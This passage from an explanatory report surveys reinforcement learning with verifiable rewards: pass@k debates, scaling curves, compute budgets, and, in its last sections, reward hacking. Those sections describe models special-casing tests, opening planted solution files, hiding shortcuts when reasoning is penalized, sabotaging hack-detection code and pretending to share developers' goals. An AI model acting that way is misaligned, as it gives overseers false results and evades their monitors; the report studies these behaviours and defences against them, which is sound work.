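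As Yue and colleagues had reported, training most often raised pass@1 and lowered pass@1024, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a puzzle about moving boxes to their targets, Qwen's pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34.0% to 51.0%. Gemma's pass@1024 on BoxNet also rose, although its pass@1 fell. Coverage seems to grow mostly where the base model rarely succeeds, because it has few existing solutions to lose. On one programming benchmark, Qwen's coverage rose or fell depending on whether the training data included 5,000 programming problems as well as mathematics.

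Cheng and colleagues gave Qwen the same 240 questions before and after training, sampled 16 responses per question each time, and used a language model to group the responses by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 487 of the trained model's 3,840 responses, or 12.7%, used a strategy that did not appear in the base model's 16 responses to the same question. In one programming task, all 16 base responses compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the 16 trained responses used binary search, which is much faster on long inputs.

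The strategies counted in the 12.7% may not have been new. If the base model uses a strategy in 5% of its responses, a sample of 16 responses will miss it 44% of the time, so a second sample from the base model would also contain some strategies "absent" from the first. Cheng and colleagues attribute their results to a change in how often the model picks each strategy. In their mathematical account, coverage can grow without any new strategy if training makes a rare but useful one more common.

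The same account explains transfer and forgetting. RLVR rewards any strategy that works on the training problems and keeps the relative probabilities the base model gave to those strategies. Whether the training helps on other problems depends on whether the most probable of these strategies work there too. For example, a policy that learns to divide a city into equal stretches would do well on the fog problem but badly on a version in which the fog slows down.

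Supervised fine-tuning strengthens only the strategies in its examples, so it should cause more forgetting. Cheng and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning both models on 40,000 mathematics solutions from Qwen3-32B:

| | RLVR on mathematics | Fine-tuning on worked solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen outside mathematics | Some tasks better, some worse | Gains on some knowledge and planning tasks, losses on many others |
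| Gemma outside mathematics | Some tasks better, some worse, often the reverse of Qwen | Worse across the board |

Fine-tuning probably hurt Gemma more because the teacher model came from the Qwen family. RLVR wasn't always better, since the fine-tuned Qwen beat both RLVR versions on graduate-level science questions. The fine-tuning runs also used a learning rate 50 times as high as the RLVR runs, which could account for some of the forgetting.

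### How small improvements make long problems solvable

A model can become able to solve new problems without learning any new step. If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, it solves the whole problem in 0.9^10 = 35% of attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time. The effect grows with length:

| Steps | 90% per step | 99% per step |
|---|---|---|
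| 1 | 90% | 99% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% |

At 100 steps, the weaker model would need about 38,000 attempts on average to succeed once, and the stronger one fewer than three.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, tested whether training adds abilities or brings out existing ones, using four artificial systems of algebra that models are unlikely to have seen in pretraining. In one, based on the Enigma cipher machine, the model combines two three-letter codes by adding the positions of their letters, counting A as 0 and wrapping around after Z, so ACZ and BBC give BDB. The researchers trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models only on single operations, then tested them on problems that required two to five operations.

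A base model failed some problems in all 128 attempts. After training, it solved 22.6% of them at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of 60% on those it could now solve. Luck in sampling can't explain a jump of that size, because a base model with a success rate above about 2.3% on a problem would very probably have solved it at least once. The success rate on whole problems tracked the product of the success rates on their separate steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

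This result can support both sides. Training only sharpened single steps, which fits the sharpening position, but it produced solutions to problems that the base model had failed every time. It also made Llama and Gemma noticeably worse at some single operations they had already mastered, while Qwen mostly kept those skills.

Composition probably matters more for agents than for school mathematics, because agent tasks can take 100 turns or more. Real steps aren't independent, though, because an agent can notice and correct a mistake, and one early misunderstanding can spoil every later step.

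### What changes inside the model

Researchers have also looked for new abilities in the models' internal activity. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) studied 13 checkpoints from the RLVR stage of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, on school arithmetic. They planted errors in correct solutions, for example by adding 3 to a number, and trained a probe, a simple classifier, to detect the errors from the model's internal activity.

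Bangera and Gupta scored the probe by how often it ranked a solution with an error above one without, where guessing gives 0.5. The score stayed between 0.80 and 0.84 at all 13 checkpoints, a range no larger than the statistical uncertainty. A second probe, meant to distinguish early checkpoints from late ones, scored 0.93 on the token with the final answer but close to 0.5 on the reasoning steps. They conclude that RLVR changed how the model presents its answer but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally.

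The experiment is a narrow test. The first checkpoint is from step 200, so the experiment can't detect earlier changes, and later training raised pass@1 by only 3.3 points, from 58.0% to 61.3%. A model could also learn to plan better without changing how it represents an arithmetic mistake. Pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found, but that is a difference of only three of the 128 test problems, so it is weak evidence for either side.

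*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found that training changed the model's internal activity during reasoning, and that the changes depended on the difficulty of the problems. It used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features, such as one that is active during basic calculation. Easy problems strengthened features for calculation and direct answers but weakened those for deliberate reasoning. Hard problems strengthened reasoning features but weakened those for calculation, and problems of medium difficulty strengthened both.

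These results show that RLVR changes how much a model uses its internal features, but they don't show that it creates new ones. The researchers compared training steps using one fixed set of features, which can't reveal a feature outside that set. The two studies' findings are compatible because they measured different things. A model could rely more on multi-step reasoning while recognizing arithmetic errors just as well as before.

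The difficulty study also complicates the overtraining account. Training on a single hard problem sometimes improved a model and sometimes left it worse than the base model. In one harmful case, the model learned to answer a geometry problem with "40" without any reasoning. GRPO strongly reinforces rare successes, including lucky ones. Chen and colleagues avoided this in their experiment on unsolved problems, which had no successes to reinforce. Training on hard problems may therefore extend what a model can solve but still be risky.

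### Whether pass@k can settle the question

A language model gives every possible response a probability above zero. As Yue and colleagues acknowledge, even choosing tokens at random would produce a correct solution after enough attempts. So in the strictest sense, the base model can already solve every problem, and RLVR can't add an ability. Testing whether RLVR adds abilities is therefore only useful with a limit on the number of attempts, and the answer can change with the limit.

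Even large samples can also miss problems that a model can already solve. A model that solves a problem in 0.3% of attempts has a 46% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so the problem can look unsolvable in one test and solvable in the next without any training. Claims that training made a problem solvable are therefore more convincing when the success rate afterward is high, as in the algebra experiment.

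Another problem is that pass@k counts correct answers reached by luck. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter measure that counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the final answer are correct. They report that RLVR extends what models can solve in mathematics and programming, and that it begins to encourage correct reasoning early in training. If base models reach more of their correct answers through bad reasoning than RLVR-trained models do, ordinary pass@k overstates the base models' ability at large k. Yue and colleagues found little sign of this when they checked answers manually, but they covered only a few problems.

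The useful value of k, the number of attempts per problem, depends on what the model is for. A user with no answer key gets one attempt, so RLVR helps even if it only raises the probability of correct answers the model could already produce. A mathematician with a proof checker can try thousands of times and may be better off with a more varied model. A developer planning another round of RLVR needs some successes among perhaps 16 rollouts per problem, and a model that has lost its rare solutions will have fewer problems to learn from.

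Developers can combine RLVR with imitation to extend what a model can solve. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) alternated the two over three rounds. In each round, they found problems that a model rarely or never solved in 256 attempts, fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and then applied GRPO. Across five models, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The method used at most 60 worked solutions per model, so a small amount of well-chosen text may overcome much of RLVR's difficulty with problems the model never solves. It still requires a teacher that can write those solutions.

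### The mathematical results of 2026

Most of these experiments used models with between 1 billion and 14 billion parameters, and none used more than 32 billion. Much stronger systems have since produced new mathematics. In 2026, for example, Tsoukalas and colleagues' system solved nine open Erdős problems. A model can't recall a solution that nobody has found, so memorization is a poor explanation for such results.

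Tsoukalas and colleagues tested a finished model and didn't compare it with its base model, so their results can't show how much of its ability came from RLVR rather than from pretraining, fine-tuning or search. Their system also generated many attempts and used Lean to pick out the correct ones, the same setting in which the smaller base models overtook their trained versions.

Developers have disclosed more about specialized provers. AlphaProof learned mostly from its own attempts to prove or disprove statements. This disclosure makes it better evidence that reinforcement learning can take a system beyond its starting point, although AlphaProof also relied on search. The published scores for Seed-Prover 1.5 and Leanstral 1.5 are also for the finished systems, so they don't isolate the contribution of RLVR. A developer could measure that contribution by comparing the base and trained models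 with the same proof checker, search method and number of attempts.

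## How gains grow with computing power, and how to divide it with pretraining

How much RLVR adds to a model also depends on how long it runs. Developers use the Chinchilla law to predict the results of a large pretraining run from small ones. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar formula for reinforcement learning, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip).

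### A curve with a ceiling

Their formula for the average pass rate R after C GPU-hours is

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling the run would approach with unlimited computing power. C_mid is the amount of computing power at which the run has made half the gain from R₀ to A, and B sets how steep the climb is. The curve is S-shaped, or sigmoid, when plotted against the logarithm of C.

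In their largest run, which trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics, A was 0.645, C_mid was 10,909 and B was 1.70. With those values, the formula gives:

| GPU-hours | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 21% |
| 10,909 | 50% |
| 25,000 | 80% |
| 50,000 | 93% |
| 100,000 | 98% |

Doubling the run from 50,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours therefore raised the pass rate by 3 percentage points at most.

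To fit the curve, Khatri and colleagues kept 1,000 of their 53,000 problems out of training and sampled 16 answers to each every 100 steps. They ignored the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when the pass rate climbs quickly and doesn't follow the curve. They tried many combinations of A and C_mid, found the best B for each, and kept the combination with the smallest squared error. When they repeated one run three times, the ceiling varied by up to 0.015, so they treated differences below 0.02 as noise.

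The formula predicted later results well. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the largest run closely matched the next 50,000. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, a curve fitted to 16,000 GPU-hours stayed accurate up to 45,000. A power law, the usual form for pretraining, did much worse. When fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the largest run, it predicted a ceiling of 100%.

The 1,000 test problems came from the same collection as the training problems, so the ceiling applies to one model on one kind of problem. Scores on AIME 2024 also rose steadily, but Khatri and colleagues leave open how well the formula predicts performance on other tasks.

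### What raises the ceiling and what only saves time

Khatri and colleagues tested design choices in two ways, which gave different results. They first changed a method similar to GRPO, in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours. Calculating the model's last layer with 32-bit numbers raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The chips that generate rollouts run different software from the chips that update the policy, and the extra precision reduces small rounding differences between them that distort the probability ratios in the update. Replacing DAPO's clipping with CISPO or GSPO also raised the ceiling, as did dropping problems that the policy already solved at least 90% of the time. Asynchronous training mostly saved time. Dividing the advantage by the standard deviation, the step that Dr. GRPO drops, made little difference.

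They then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and undid them one at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. This time the versions all reached about the same ceiling and differed mainly in speed. With DAPO's clipping, for example, B was 1.77 instead of 2.01.

The results disagree partly because some of the fixes overlap. The 32-bit calculation helps a lot when training uses GRPO-style clipping, but it made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once it used CISPO. The ceilings from the first set of tests are also less certain, because they come from short runs and the original method became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours.

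Making the run itself bigger raised the ceiling more clearly:

| Run | Ceiling | GPU-hours to half the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ScaleRL | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| Rollouts of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 0.645 | 11,272 |
| Batches of 2,048 instead of 768 | 0.645 | 10,909 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 0.710 | 4,242 |

Longer rollouts and larger batches slow early progress, so a developer who compared methods only on short runs would probably reject them. The larger model surpassed the smaller model's best performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

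### A straight line for shorter runs

Many runs stop well before the ceiling. Over a limited range, a simpler formula fits about as well:

R(C) = R_ref + b · log₁₀(C/C_ref).

R_ref is the pass rate at a reference amount of compute, C_ref, and b is the gain from each tenfold increase in compute. The sigmoid gives b = 2.3 · B · f(1 − f) · (A − R₀), where f is the share of the total gain, A − R₀, already made. In the run with B = 1.70, b is 98% of the total gain at the halfway point but only 25% at 50,000 GPU-hours. A straight line with the curve's slope at the halfway point would pass the ceiling before compute grew tenfold, because only half of the gain is left.

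Cheng and colleagues compared the two formulas, a straight line and a sigmoid, on Qwen3-14B-Base. They fitted both to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. Both fits were almost perfect, so they didn't show which formula would better predict the later steps. After step 200, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run that included programming problems leveled off as the sigmoid predicted. Both formulas were reliable for mathematics tests but less so for programming and planning.

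These tests extend the curves by a factor of two or three, but Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, predicted performance in two video games at up to a hundred times the compute. Their predictions worked only when they ranked the players against each other with Elo ratings, as in chess. Average game scores were much harder to predict.

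It is also uncertain how reinforcement learning compares with letting a model think for longer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026) examines an estimate that the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord based on OpenAI's charts for o1. There, a hundred times as much reinforcement learning raised the AIME score from about 33% to 66%, while a hundred times as much computation per answer raised it from about 20% to 80%. Ord concludes that matching the gain from longer thinking would take roughly 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Epoch AI replies that the charts have few data points and no numbers on the compute axis, and that the slope depends on the method. In Khatri and colleagues' comparison, ScaleRL's slope was more than twice GRPO's.

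### The chess study

The sigmoid describes training from a given base model, so it can't show how much to spend on the base model in the first place. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this with chess, where small models can play reasonably well and a program can check every move. They trained models in three stages:

1. They pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on up to about 52 billion tokens of human games. Each move takes four tokens, and the vocabulary has only 81.
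2. They fine-tuned the models on artificial reasoning, which lists several ways the game could continue and then picks the best.
3. They applied GRPO to chess puzzles with one correct solution. The reward was 1 if every move was right and 0 otherwise.

The main analysis covers 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, using models with 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters.

A model's pretraining loss predicted its score after reinforcement learning very well. The rank correlation between the two, ignoring its sign, was 0.93 after a small amount of reinforcement learning and 0.99 after the largest amount. Models that had trained on more games also improved faster. Shen and colleagues combine the two findings in one formula:

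R = f(L) + g(N, T) · log₁₀(C_RL/C_ref).

L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens and C_RL the compute for reinforcement learning. The function f gives the score at the reference amount of compute, and g gives the gain from each tenfold increase. The typical error was about 2 percentage points when each run was predicted from all the others, but about 5 points when every run of the largest model was predicted from the smaller models' runs, so the formula is less reliable for models larger than those used to fit it.

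Reinforcement learning takes about 10 arithmetic operations per parameter per token, compared with 6 for pretraining. Of those 10, two generate the token, two compute its probability under the reference model, and six update the policy.

For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share of computing power for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. On a small budget, extra pretraining helped more because reinforcement learning did little for a weak model. Some of the later rise is probably due to the fixed model size, since a model this small gains less and less from further games. When Shen and colleagues used the formula to choose the model size as well, the best share rose only from about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model to 28% for a 680-million-parameter one. Performance changed very little near the best split, so a developer would lose little by missing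 it slightly.

These shares are best for pass@1. For pass@16, reinforcement learning added little to the larger models, and more pretraining was often a better use of the same compute.

On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the fine-tuned model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves that the model already preferred. This helps explain the small gains in pass@16 and fits both sides of the dispute over whether RLVR adds abilities. The models learned to consider more alternatives but not to look further ahead, and they still struggled with lines longer than five moves.

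Shen and colleagues then checked the pattern on ordinary text. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter language model on 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical text, and saved 14 versions along the way. They fine-tuned each version, then trained it with reinforcement learning on about 25,000 mathematics problems. Versions with a lower pretraining loss again scored higher, and those pretrained on more text improved faster. They used only one model size and didn't look for the best way to divide compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning.

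### What this implies when text is limited

If the chess pattern holds for large language models, a model pretrained on less text starts from a higher loss and gains less from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. In Shen and colleagues' fits, ten times as many pretraining tokens added 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points to that gain. A model ten times as large added only 0.4 to 1.4 points, so enlarging the model makes up for only part of the missing text.

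A developer without enough new text can still improve a model by adding reinforcement learning, but each further gain of the same size takes ten times as much compute as the one before. The best shares in the chess study don't apply to this case, because they hold only if the supply of text can keep growing. If the total compute budget grew a hundredfold and reinforcement learning's share rose from 20% to 28%, the pretraining budget would still grow ninetyfold. Such a developer would probably want to devote a larger share of compute to reinforcement learning.

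The study didn't test that case. Its models trained on each game only once, so it can't show whether repeating text would help as much as new text. Chess also differs from language in that a chess model doesn't need general knowledge, and the part of the loss that depends on the amount of data shrank much faster in chess, with an exponent of 0.68 compared with about 0.28 for language. Shen and colleagues caution that their numbers aren't predictions for language models. Even their language model has less than a thousandth as many parameters as DeepSeek-V4.

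### At most one bit per rollout

One explanation for the cost of reinforcement learning is that each rollout provides very little information. If a policy solves a problem with probability p, a pass-or-fail reward carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, as *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) explains. This is 1 bit at p = 50%, 0.54 bits at 12.5% and 0.08 bits at 1%. A policy that fails 99% of the time learns little from another failure, because the failure was almost certain.

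In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Ord compares how much information a model can get from reinforcement learning and from pretraining. A token of text carries up to 16 bits for a model that knows nothing, but about 3 bits for most of pretraining, when the model can already guess much of the text. By that estimate, 10,000 tokens of text offer 30,000 bits, while a reinforcement learning rollout of the same length offers at most one. For an agent task that takes a million tokens, the ratio is 3 million to one.

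Reinforcement learning is even less efficient on hard tasks. In *bits per sample*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel assumes that raising a pass rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 takes as much compute as raising it from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. Under that assumption, a policy that starts with a very low pass rate would spend most of its training receiving rewards that carry almost no information. Developers avoid much of this problem by starting from a capable base model and choosing problems it can sometimes solve.

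Ord acknowledges that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that some bits are more useful than others. Knowing whether an attempt succeeded is almost always useful, while the exact wording of a careless online comment is worth little. Partial credit can also carry more than one bit, although Ord doubts that a model could use more than a few.

Reinforcement learning raised DeepSeek-R1-Zero's AIME score about fivefold with very little information. The model's 5.3 million rollouts provided at most 5.3 million bits about which answers were correct, or less than a megabyte. At 3 bits per token, its base model's pretraining text contained about 8 million times as much. This was probably enough because choosing among things a model can already do takes little information. Picking one of a thousand known strategies, for example, takes only about 10 bits.

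Ord suggests that the lack of information instead limits how broadly models improve, so reinforcement learning makes them much better at the tasks they train on but improves other abilities less than pretraining does. The evidence is mixed, since training on mathematics helped Cheng and colleagues' models in some other subjects and hurt them in others.

### How much of the training budget goes to reinforcement learning

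Few developers publish how they divide computing power between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues calculate that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took about 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. They also report that reinforcement learning compute grew more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to o3, and by a similar factor from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4, but reinforcement learning's share of total compute can't be calculated from these increases.

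The highest share of compute reported for reinforcement learning in a 2026 model comes from a secondhand source. According to *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a blog post by the digital agency Digital Applied, the programming company Cursor disclosed that it spent more compute on reinforcement learning for Composer 1.5 than on pretraining the base model. Composer 1.5 specializes in programming, so its share may not be typical of general-purpose models.

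Scaling up reinforcement learning adds relatively little to total training compute only at first. If reinforcement learning starts at 3.75% of pretraining compute, increasing it tenfold raises the total by about a third. Another tenfold increase multiplies the total by about 3.5. If each tenfold increase brings a similar gain, later gains will require much more additional compute than early ones did.

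The final training run is also only part of what a developer spends on compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. The shares were 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, both Chinese companies. Most of the rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released.

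Reinforcement learning's share of computing power also depends on whether developers count arithmetic or chip time, because generating rollouts uses chips inefficiently. The model writes a rollout one token at a time, and the chip reads the model's parameters from memory for each token. In pretraining, the chip processes thousands of tokens each time it reads the parameters. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) identifies memory speed as the main limit when rollouts are long.

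Suppose a chip can read 4 terabytes a second and perform 10^15 operations a second. An 8-billion-parameter model stored at 2 bytes per parameter takes up 16 gigabytes, so reading it takes 4 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token takes 0.016 milliseconds, so the chip's arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. Writing 250 rollouts at once would make the two times equal, because the rollouts can share each reading of the parameters. But the chip also has to store and read the earlier text of every rollout, which takes more memory as the rollouts get longer.

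In Khatri and colleagues' standard runs, 64 of the 80 chips generated rollouts and 16 updated the policy. By Shen and colleagues' count, generating a token takes a third as much arithmetic as training on it. If all the chips were busy, each chip generating rollouts therefore did about a twelfth as much useful arithmetic as each chip updating the policy.

Denain and Wu assume that chips run at 15% to 35% of their maximum speed in pretraining and 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning, although their appendix gives 1% to 10% for reinforcement learning. In the chess study, the best split gave reinforcement learning 28% of the arithmetic. If chips ran at 25% of their maximum speed in pretraining and 10% in reinforcement learning, that 28% would take about half of the chip time.

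## Reward hacking and other side effects

A longer run also gives the policy more chances to find answers that score well without doing what the task was meant to require. This is called reward hacking, and it predates RLVR. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, from December 2016, describes an agent trained on a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The agent drove in circles, hitting the same few targets repeatedly, and never finished the race.

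Gaps in a verifier are often accidental, such as a missing test, and may do little harm while few rollouts earn reward because of them. Reward hacking begins when training makes those rollouts more common.

### How training finds a gap in the tests

Two tests of the earlier faulty fog program, which counts only complete 9-mile stretches, might require 2,048 minutes for 72 miles and 2,133 for 75. The proper repair is to correct the division, but the policy could instead add a line that returns 2,133 whenever the width is 75. Both tests would pass, but a user who enters 76 miles would still get 2,048 minutes instead of 2,162.

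Suppose that before training, the policy attempts a proper repair in 99% of rollouts and succeeds in 10% of those attempts. In the other 1% it adds the special case, which always passes. The verifier scores 99% of rollouts correctly, but the special case passes ten times as often as an attempted repair, so training favors it. In the simplified policy used earlier to explain entropy collapse, with one adjustable score for each approach, the special case takes about 50 updates to grow from 1% of rollouts to 10%, and only about 15 more to reach 90%, at which point the same verifier scores about 90% of rollouts incorrectly.

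The outcome depends on how hard proper repairs are. If they succeeded 90% of the time, the special case would at first spread only a ninth as fast. The policy also gets better at proper repairs during training, so on many tasks they may become its usual solution before the shortcut does.

### How often models take shortcuts

METR, an organization that tests frontier models, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had reward hacked in 30.4% of its attempts at a set of AI research tasks, but in only 0.7% of its attempts at a broader set of software tasks. The model could see the scoring program in the research tasks, which probably explains most of the difference.

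People and model judges who review rollouts can miss hacks. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) avoids this problem by planting opportunities to hack that a program can monitor. It adds a folder with the solution and the tests to each of 89 command-line tasks, and logs every time an agent opens those files. The table shows how often five models opened them under four different prompts.

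| Model | No warning | Vague warning about a vulnerability | Told to avoid solutions and tests | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 1.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

Roth and colleagues consider the vague warning the most realistic case, since a developer who knew the exact weakness could remove it. The warning roughly halved the rate for four of the models. Gemini's rate went up, but with fewer than 90 runs per prompt, the increase could be due to chance.

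The first column probably overstates the problem, because a note in the folder explained what the files were but didn't forbid opening them, and in one rollout Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the tests and offered to redo the work without them. But all the rates are too low in that they leave out other kinds of cheating, and an agent that cheated in another way counted as honest. With the vague warning, agents hacked more often on harder tasks, as one would expect from the fog example.

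Hack rates differ widely between benchmarks. Roth and colleagues also ran four of the models, all but Gemini, on ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the written instructions, so an agent can pass only by violating the instructions. The models did this on 78% to 100% of tasks. On a third benchmark, EvilGenie, they hacked at most 2% of the time. Of the four, GLM-5.2 hacked most often on the planted folders but least often on ImpossibleBench, so we can learn little about a model from its hack rate without knowing which test was used.

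It is unclear whether reward hacking is declining. In early 2026, Barber and Denain wrote that models had become less prone to it over the past year, although robust graders were still their interviewees' top priority. But *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apollo Research and OpenAI, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, has the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR has evaluated in its standard agent setup.

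### Hidden tests, repaired graders and reviewed rollouts

The simplest defense is to test the policy on cases it hasn't seen. A third test with a width of 76 miles would catch the special case in the fog program. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark of long programming tasks, uses public test suites for some of its tasks, so its developers added altered versions of them with different correct answers. The grader also runs the agent's code without permission to read the expected outputs or change the reward, and gives 0 if any of the tests fail to run. The developers attacked their own verifiers during development to find remaining weaknesses.

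*The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, examined what agents still do after such repairs. The team had removed later changes from each repository's history, since they might contain the fix, and had cut off internet access for tasks that didn't need it. In 4.3% of rollouts, the agent still retrieved some form of the published solution. Those rollouts passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% for all rollouts. Rollouts in which the agent tampered with the tests passed 47% of the time. Tampering may still have helped, because agents may try it mostly when they are stuck.

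The team then added a monitor that reviews each rollout's commands, files and network access during training, and penalizes the policy for suspicious ones. A reviewing agent also regularly reads a sample of rollouts to look for new kinds of shortcut, which the team adds to the monitor's list. The table gives averages over three software benchmarks. The last row is the sum of the other two.

| | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
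|---|---|---|
| Passed with no shortcut detected | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a shortcut detected | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed the tests | 68.8% | 61.1% |

A developer who looked only at the test results would have preferred the model trained without the monitor. The true improvement is probably smaller than 20 points, because the same monitor set the penalties and measured the result. If the policy learned a shortcut that the monitor doesn't detect, the measurement counts it as a legitimate solution. An independent review of the rollouts would be better evidence.

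Repairing the grader helped with web pages too. When a judge saw only the source code and screenshots, the policy learned to raise its score by writing longer and longer code. A judge that operated the page in a browser gave better results on held-out tasks, and code length stayed stable. The Qwen team concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as the policy improves, so developers have to keep updating the verifier. The team's experiments support this for software but don't show how often updates are needed.

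### Penalizing the written reasoning

A shortcut often appears in a model's reasoning before the model takes it, so a developer might consider penalizing reasoning that mentions one. The penalty can lead the model to give up the shortcut, or to keep taking it without mentioning it.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the run by reading the reasoning would have seen a large improvement and missed many of the remaining shortcuts. Google gives this case as an example of why it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

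The Qwen team's monitor penalizes recorded actions rather than thoughts. Actions are harder to hide, because an agent has to open a file to use it, but the policy can still shift to actions that the monitor doesn't recognize.

Even without such a penalty, a model's reasoning is an incomplete record. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity detected signs that the model was aware of being graded in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

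### From cheating on tests to other misbehavior

A model that special-cases a test produces a bad program and, more worryingly, may also learn to exploit evaluators in general. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how a shortcut for one task could grow into a habit of pursuing whatever the evaluator can be made to reward.

*Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, November 2025) tested how far such learning can spread. The researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, either in its training text or in the prompt, and then trained it on production coding environments at Anthropic that were open to cheating. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways that the training had never rewarded. It cooperated with users who had malicious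 aims and pretended to share its developers' goals. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage that code in 12% of attempts.

Ordinary safety training with chat prompts made the model behave well in chats, but the misbehavior persisted in agent tasks. Three remedies worked better:

- Preventing the cheating in the first place.
- Using more varied situations in safety training.
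- Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, which the researchers call inoculation prompting. The model still cheated almost every time, but other misbehavior fell by 75% to 90%.

The third remedy probably works because a model learns from its pretraining text that people who cheat also tend to do other bad things. If the prompt permits the shortcut, taking it is no longer a sign of bad character, so training on it strengthens those other bad behaviors less.

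The study shows that this can happen in realistic environments, but not how often it happens in ordinary training, because the researchers chose environments that were easy to exploit and told the model about the exploits. Højmark and colleagues describe inoculation prompting as a partial fix that can still lead to unwanted generalization. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can leave a model that passes ordinary tests but still misbehaves when particular triggers appear.

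### Models that pursue the reward itself

Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts on it. The boat agent hacked its reward without any concept of a reward. A reward-seeking model might repair the fog program properly, but only because it expects the grader to catch a special case. It behaves well until it believes the grader rewards something else or isn't checking its work.

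Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that seeks reward acts like one that doesn't whenever the grader rewards the right thing. Højmark and colleagues told the two apart by changing what a model believes about its grader. They fine-tuned two copies of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other's, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership prefers finishing the task. They then gave both copies a programming task that the model could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

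They did this with two checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training:

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

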